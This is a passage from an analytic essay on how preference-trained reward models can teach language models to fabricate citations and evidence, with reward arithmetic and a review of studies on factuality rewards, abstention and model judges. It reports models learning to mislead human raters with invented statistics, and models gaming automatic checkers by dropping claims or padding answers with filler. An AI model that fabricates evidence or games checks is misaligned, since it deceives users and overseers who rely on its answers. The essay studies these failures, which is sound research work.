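Developers train reward models on raters' choices, so a rater who favours an answer because of a citation she hasn't opened also affects answers she will never see.

### How a habit becomes a reward

The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one beats the other. Suppose two answers about cold water at bedtime are alike, except that one has more cited claims, by one standard deviation. With the coefficients that Miroyan and colleagues estimated, the answer with more cited claims should win 57.1 per cent of votes if the cited pages support the claims (a score advantage of 0.285) and 56.8 per cent if they are irrelevant (0.273). A reward model that matched these votes perfectly would reward citing an irrelevant trial almost as much as citing one that supported the claim.

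A reward model would also need a great many votes to learn the difference between supporting and irrelevant citations. When contests are close to even, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2/√*n* for *n* votes, and the standard error of the gap between two unrelated coefficients is about 2.8/√*n*. A gap of 0.012 would reach two standard errors only after some 220,000 votes. The finding itself also calls for caution, because Miroyan and colleagues analysed support in only about 800 conversations. The standard error of their gap is therefore at least 0.1, and the true coefficient for supporting citations could be 0.2 higher than the one for irrelevant citations. In that case raters would choose the properly supported answer about 55 per cent of the time, and a reward model could learn to do the same.

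Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, and a constant β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If β is 0.1, a score advantage of 0.273 multiplies the odds by e^2.73, or about 15. A model that was equally likely to write a plain answer and one with extra irrelevant citations would, after training, write the one with citations 94 per cent of the time, although raters preferred it only 57 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, and β varies, so these figures are only an illustration.

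For training to produce invention, the model must also be able to supply the rewarded feature easily. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so if a model occasionally makes up citations, training can make it do so more often. A citation that supports the claim takes more work to produce than an invented one. The rest of the reward must not penalize invention enough to cancel the gain, which is the condition *w* > *q*·*c* again.

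Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Hallucination to Scheming* that models fabricate citations because training rewarded "fluent, citation-shaped completions". They treat this explanation as established, but their paper classifies kinds of deception and does not test it. Models could also learn to fabricate citations from predicting text, or from benchmarks that reward guessing, even without ratings. Separating these causes requires comparing a model before and after training on ratings.

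### An early test and a failed replication

Wen and colleagues made this comparison with small models and rewards designed to imitate human ratings. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people with a few minutes per item accepted more of their wrong answers. On questions about a text, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. On computer programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but people found the later inventions more convincing, and one rater agreed with an answer partly because of statistics the model had made up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that ordinary training would do this. They found that the training code had cut the texts so short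 that about 87 per cent of the questions could not be answered, and that the reward model never saw the text. When they corrected both faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They repeated only one of the three experiments, without human judges. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the faults may not explain all of the original result.

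Like a rater who can't look anything up, a reward model that can't see the text can score an argument only on how it reads. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate real raters. In the version that corrected the faults, the reward still came from a model of people's preferences, yet training made the answers more accurate. Ratings may therefore encourage invention mainly when neither the model nor its judge has the means to get the answer right.

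### Adding checks to the reward

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. That was possible because their questions had known answers. A long answer about sleep research has no answer key, and checking one by hand costs about $4, according to an estimate that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cite. They used a program called VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. They cut the time this takes from two minutes per answer to less than five seconds, which made it fast enough to use during training. Their reward was

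*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ·ln(1 + *F*) + μ·*W*.

Here *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that the search supported. *W* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards supported detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

Rewarding accuracy alone gives the model a reason to leave things out. If a further claim has a probability *p* of being supported, adding it changes the expected value of the first term by

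(*p* − *F*/(*T* + 1))/(*T* + 2).

If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, adding another claim raises the score on average only if *p*, the claim's chance of being right, is above 73 per cent. A claim that is 70 per cent likely to be right therefore lowers the score, though a reader might want to know it. As training removes the weaker claims, the answer's accuracy rises, and so does the threshold for the remaining ones. The reward for detail lowers the threshold, to about 65 per cent in this example if λ is 0.1.

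Chen and colleagues write that rewarding accuracy alone made their model's answers much shorter and less detailed. Their published figures show a loss of detail most clearly at an earlier stage, when they trained a small Llama model to imitate the most accurate of ten answers to each question. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 45 to 56 per cent, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The reinforcement learning that followed had a different effect, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which another model, GPT-4o, rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

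| What the reward counted | Claims with support | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
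| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With accuracy as the only reward, the total number of checkable claims fell from about 46 to 40, but many more of them were supported. Some of the correct detail was irrelevant. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration lawyer and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

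The separate reward for detail increased the number of supported claims. But when Chen and colleagues gave it the larger weight, the number of unsupported claims also rose, from 10.8 to 17.0, as one would expect if the model was including claims it was less likely to get right. For their main model, they left out the reward for detail and relied on accuracy and relevance. All these figures come from automatic checks, with no human validation, and "unsupported" means only that the search found no support, so some of those claims may be true.

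Other experiments show the loss of detail more plainly. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward for accuracy alone nearly doubled one model's score for supported content, from 0.214 to 0.412, but the model's coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 0.459 to 0.334. Another model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The paper attributes these losses to a reward that penalised unsupported content but not missing content, and its remedy is to reward specific points that the answer should contain.

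Training can also remove mostly false claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), training with a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved documents reduced the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of claims that were correct rose from 29 to 63 per cent. A reader who judged the biographies by their amount of detail would have rated the more reliable ones lower.

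### How far the model resembles a liar

A liar who fears being checked leaves out details such as the card payment, and a model trained only on accuracy similarly leaves out claims that a checker would probably reject. The model may also be able to add details that can't be checked, as the burglar does with the rain on the awning. VeriScore counts only claims that it could in principle verify, so a vague remark about how refreshing cold water is would not lower the model's score.

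A liar judges the risk of being caught afresh in each conversation, and may talk more freely to a friend than to a detective, whereas training changes how a language model answers in general, including when nobody is checking. Missing detail in an alibi is weak evidence that the speaker is lying, but in an answer from a model that has learned to drop doubtful claims, it may mean that the model has left out what it would have got wrong.

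Models trained this way can also pad their answers with facts that are true, checkable and useless. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested several training methods and found such filler in about two-fifths of the answers from every method that produced long ones. One reward combined accuracy with relevance, but it rose with the amount of filler because accuracy outweighed relevance. Other rewards gave credit for length, format or brevity, and their scores conflicted with one another and with standard tests of accuracy. Adding checks to the reward can therefore remove the incentive to invent detail without removing the incentive to look well informed.

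### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

If a model doesn't know who ran a sleep trial, the best answer may be to say so. *KARL* (2026) describes a small Llama model that was rewarded only for correct answers to short factual questions. The model got more questions right, but it stopped admitting ignorance altogether and gave many false answers, as one would expect when grading rewards guessing.

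Giving some credit for "I don't know" is an obvious remedy, but the amount of credit can matter less than it seems. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the program measures each answer's reward against the group's average, in standard deviations. Suppose a group of *n* answers contains *k* admissions of ignorance and no correct answers. Each admission then has an advantage of

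√((*n* − *k*)/*k*),

whatever the size of the credit, as long as an admission earns more than a wrong answer. With two admissions among eight answers, the advantage is 1.73 whether the credit is tiny or generous. *KARL* found that groups of this kind dominate what the model learns about admitting ignorance. If the model starts to say "I don't know" every time, all its answers earn the same and it has nothing further to learn from. The paper therefore first trains the model to find out what it can answer, then adjusts the reward to those limits.

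*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results from giving models a fixed credit for not answering. A moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments used questions whose answers a program can check, and false details are easiest to penalize on such questions.

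A model can also be honest by being less precise. *Selective abstraction*, the method in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), makes only the uncertain parts of an answer more general. If a model had low confidence in the year of a real sleep trial, it could write "in the 2010s" instead of "in 2017". A threshold sets how confident the model must be to keep a detail, and raising it makes the answer more reliable but less informative. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to do this themselves, or to decline when even a general answer would be a guess. According to the paper, the method doesn't guarantee correct answers and can inherit errors from the models and data that set its targets.

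### Automatic checks and model judges

Developers could object that unaided votes now matter less, because training increasingly uses automatic checks and model judges. This is a good objection for code that a program can run, but a much weaker one for a chatbot's claims about a sleep trial. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, describe training in which programs check answers in mathematics and coding, while reward models cover most other requests. They argue that neither approach suits long factual answers, because no program can check them precisely and even the best language models are unreliable judges of whether they are true. They trained a research model at Meta, so their results don't show how much each kind of reward contributes to a particular commercial chatbot.

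Training on problems with checkable answers doesn't automatically make a model more careful about facts. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models from around the start of 2025, trained to work through problems step by step, with ordinary models from the same developers. The search supported a smaller share of the reasoning models' claims: 45 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 against 55 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and 38 per cent for QwQ against 51 per cent for Qwen 2.5. Chen and colleagues suspect that the developers had concentrated on mathematics and coding and neglected factual accuracy, but they didn't test this.

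When GPT-4o judged which answers followed instructions better, it preferred QwQ's to Qwen's 68 per cent of the time. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims and more unsupported ones, so a developer who relied on this judge would have rewarded the model that made more unsupported claims. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers for their detail, because they may also have been better organised or more relevant. GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-R1's answers to DeepSeek-V3's 55 per cent of the time, although R1's had fewer supported claims.

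Human preferences can also still affect the reward after developers add automatic checks. The method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks facts, but it also penalizes excessive length and, to keep answers readable, adds a score from a reward model trained on preferences. If that model has learned to score answers with citations higher, the factual part of the reward has to outweigh the increase.

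Some of the preference for specifics comes from instructions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* points out that researchers have told both human and model judges to favour specific answers, in work on conversation and on factual questions. Judges who follow such an instruction will reward a precise guess over a cautious, general answer unless they notice that the guess is wrong. Even without that instruction, the model judges that Hou and colleagues tested favoured diverse sources more strongly than researchers did, although the models could not open any of the sources.

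Model judges don't always favour the fuller answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to keep a model from giving brief, uninformative answers to avoid errors. It rewarded the model whenever a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, and told the judge to ignore accuracy. The judge still consistently preferred the trained model's shorter answers. The paper suggests that the many false claims in the longer answers counted against them, which would mean that the judge detected at least some inventions despite its instructions.

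Telling a model judge to look for checkable detail may not help it much either. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 true and false statements by people, with and without access to research on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was about 55 per cent either way, close to the human average. Models that consulted research on the verifiability approach were not noticeably better at telling truths from lies, but they were more suspicious. They called only 32 per cent of statements true, compared with about 60 per cent for models without research on any of the theories.
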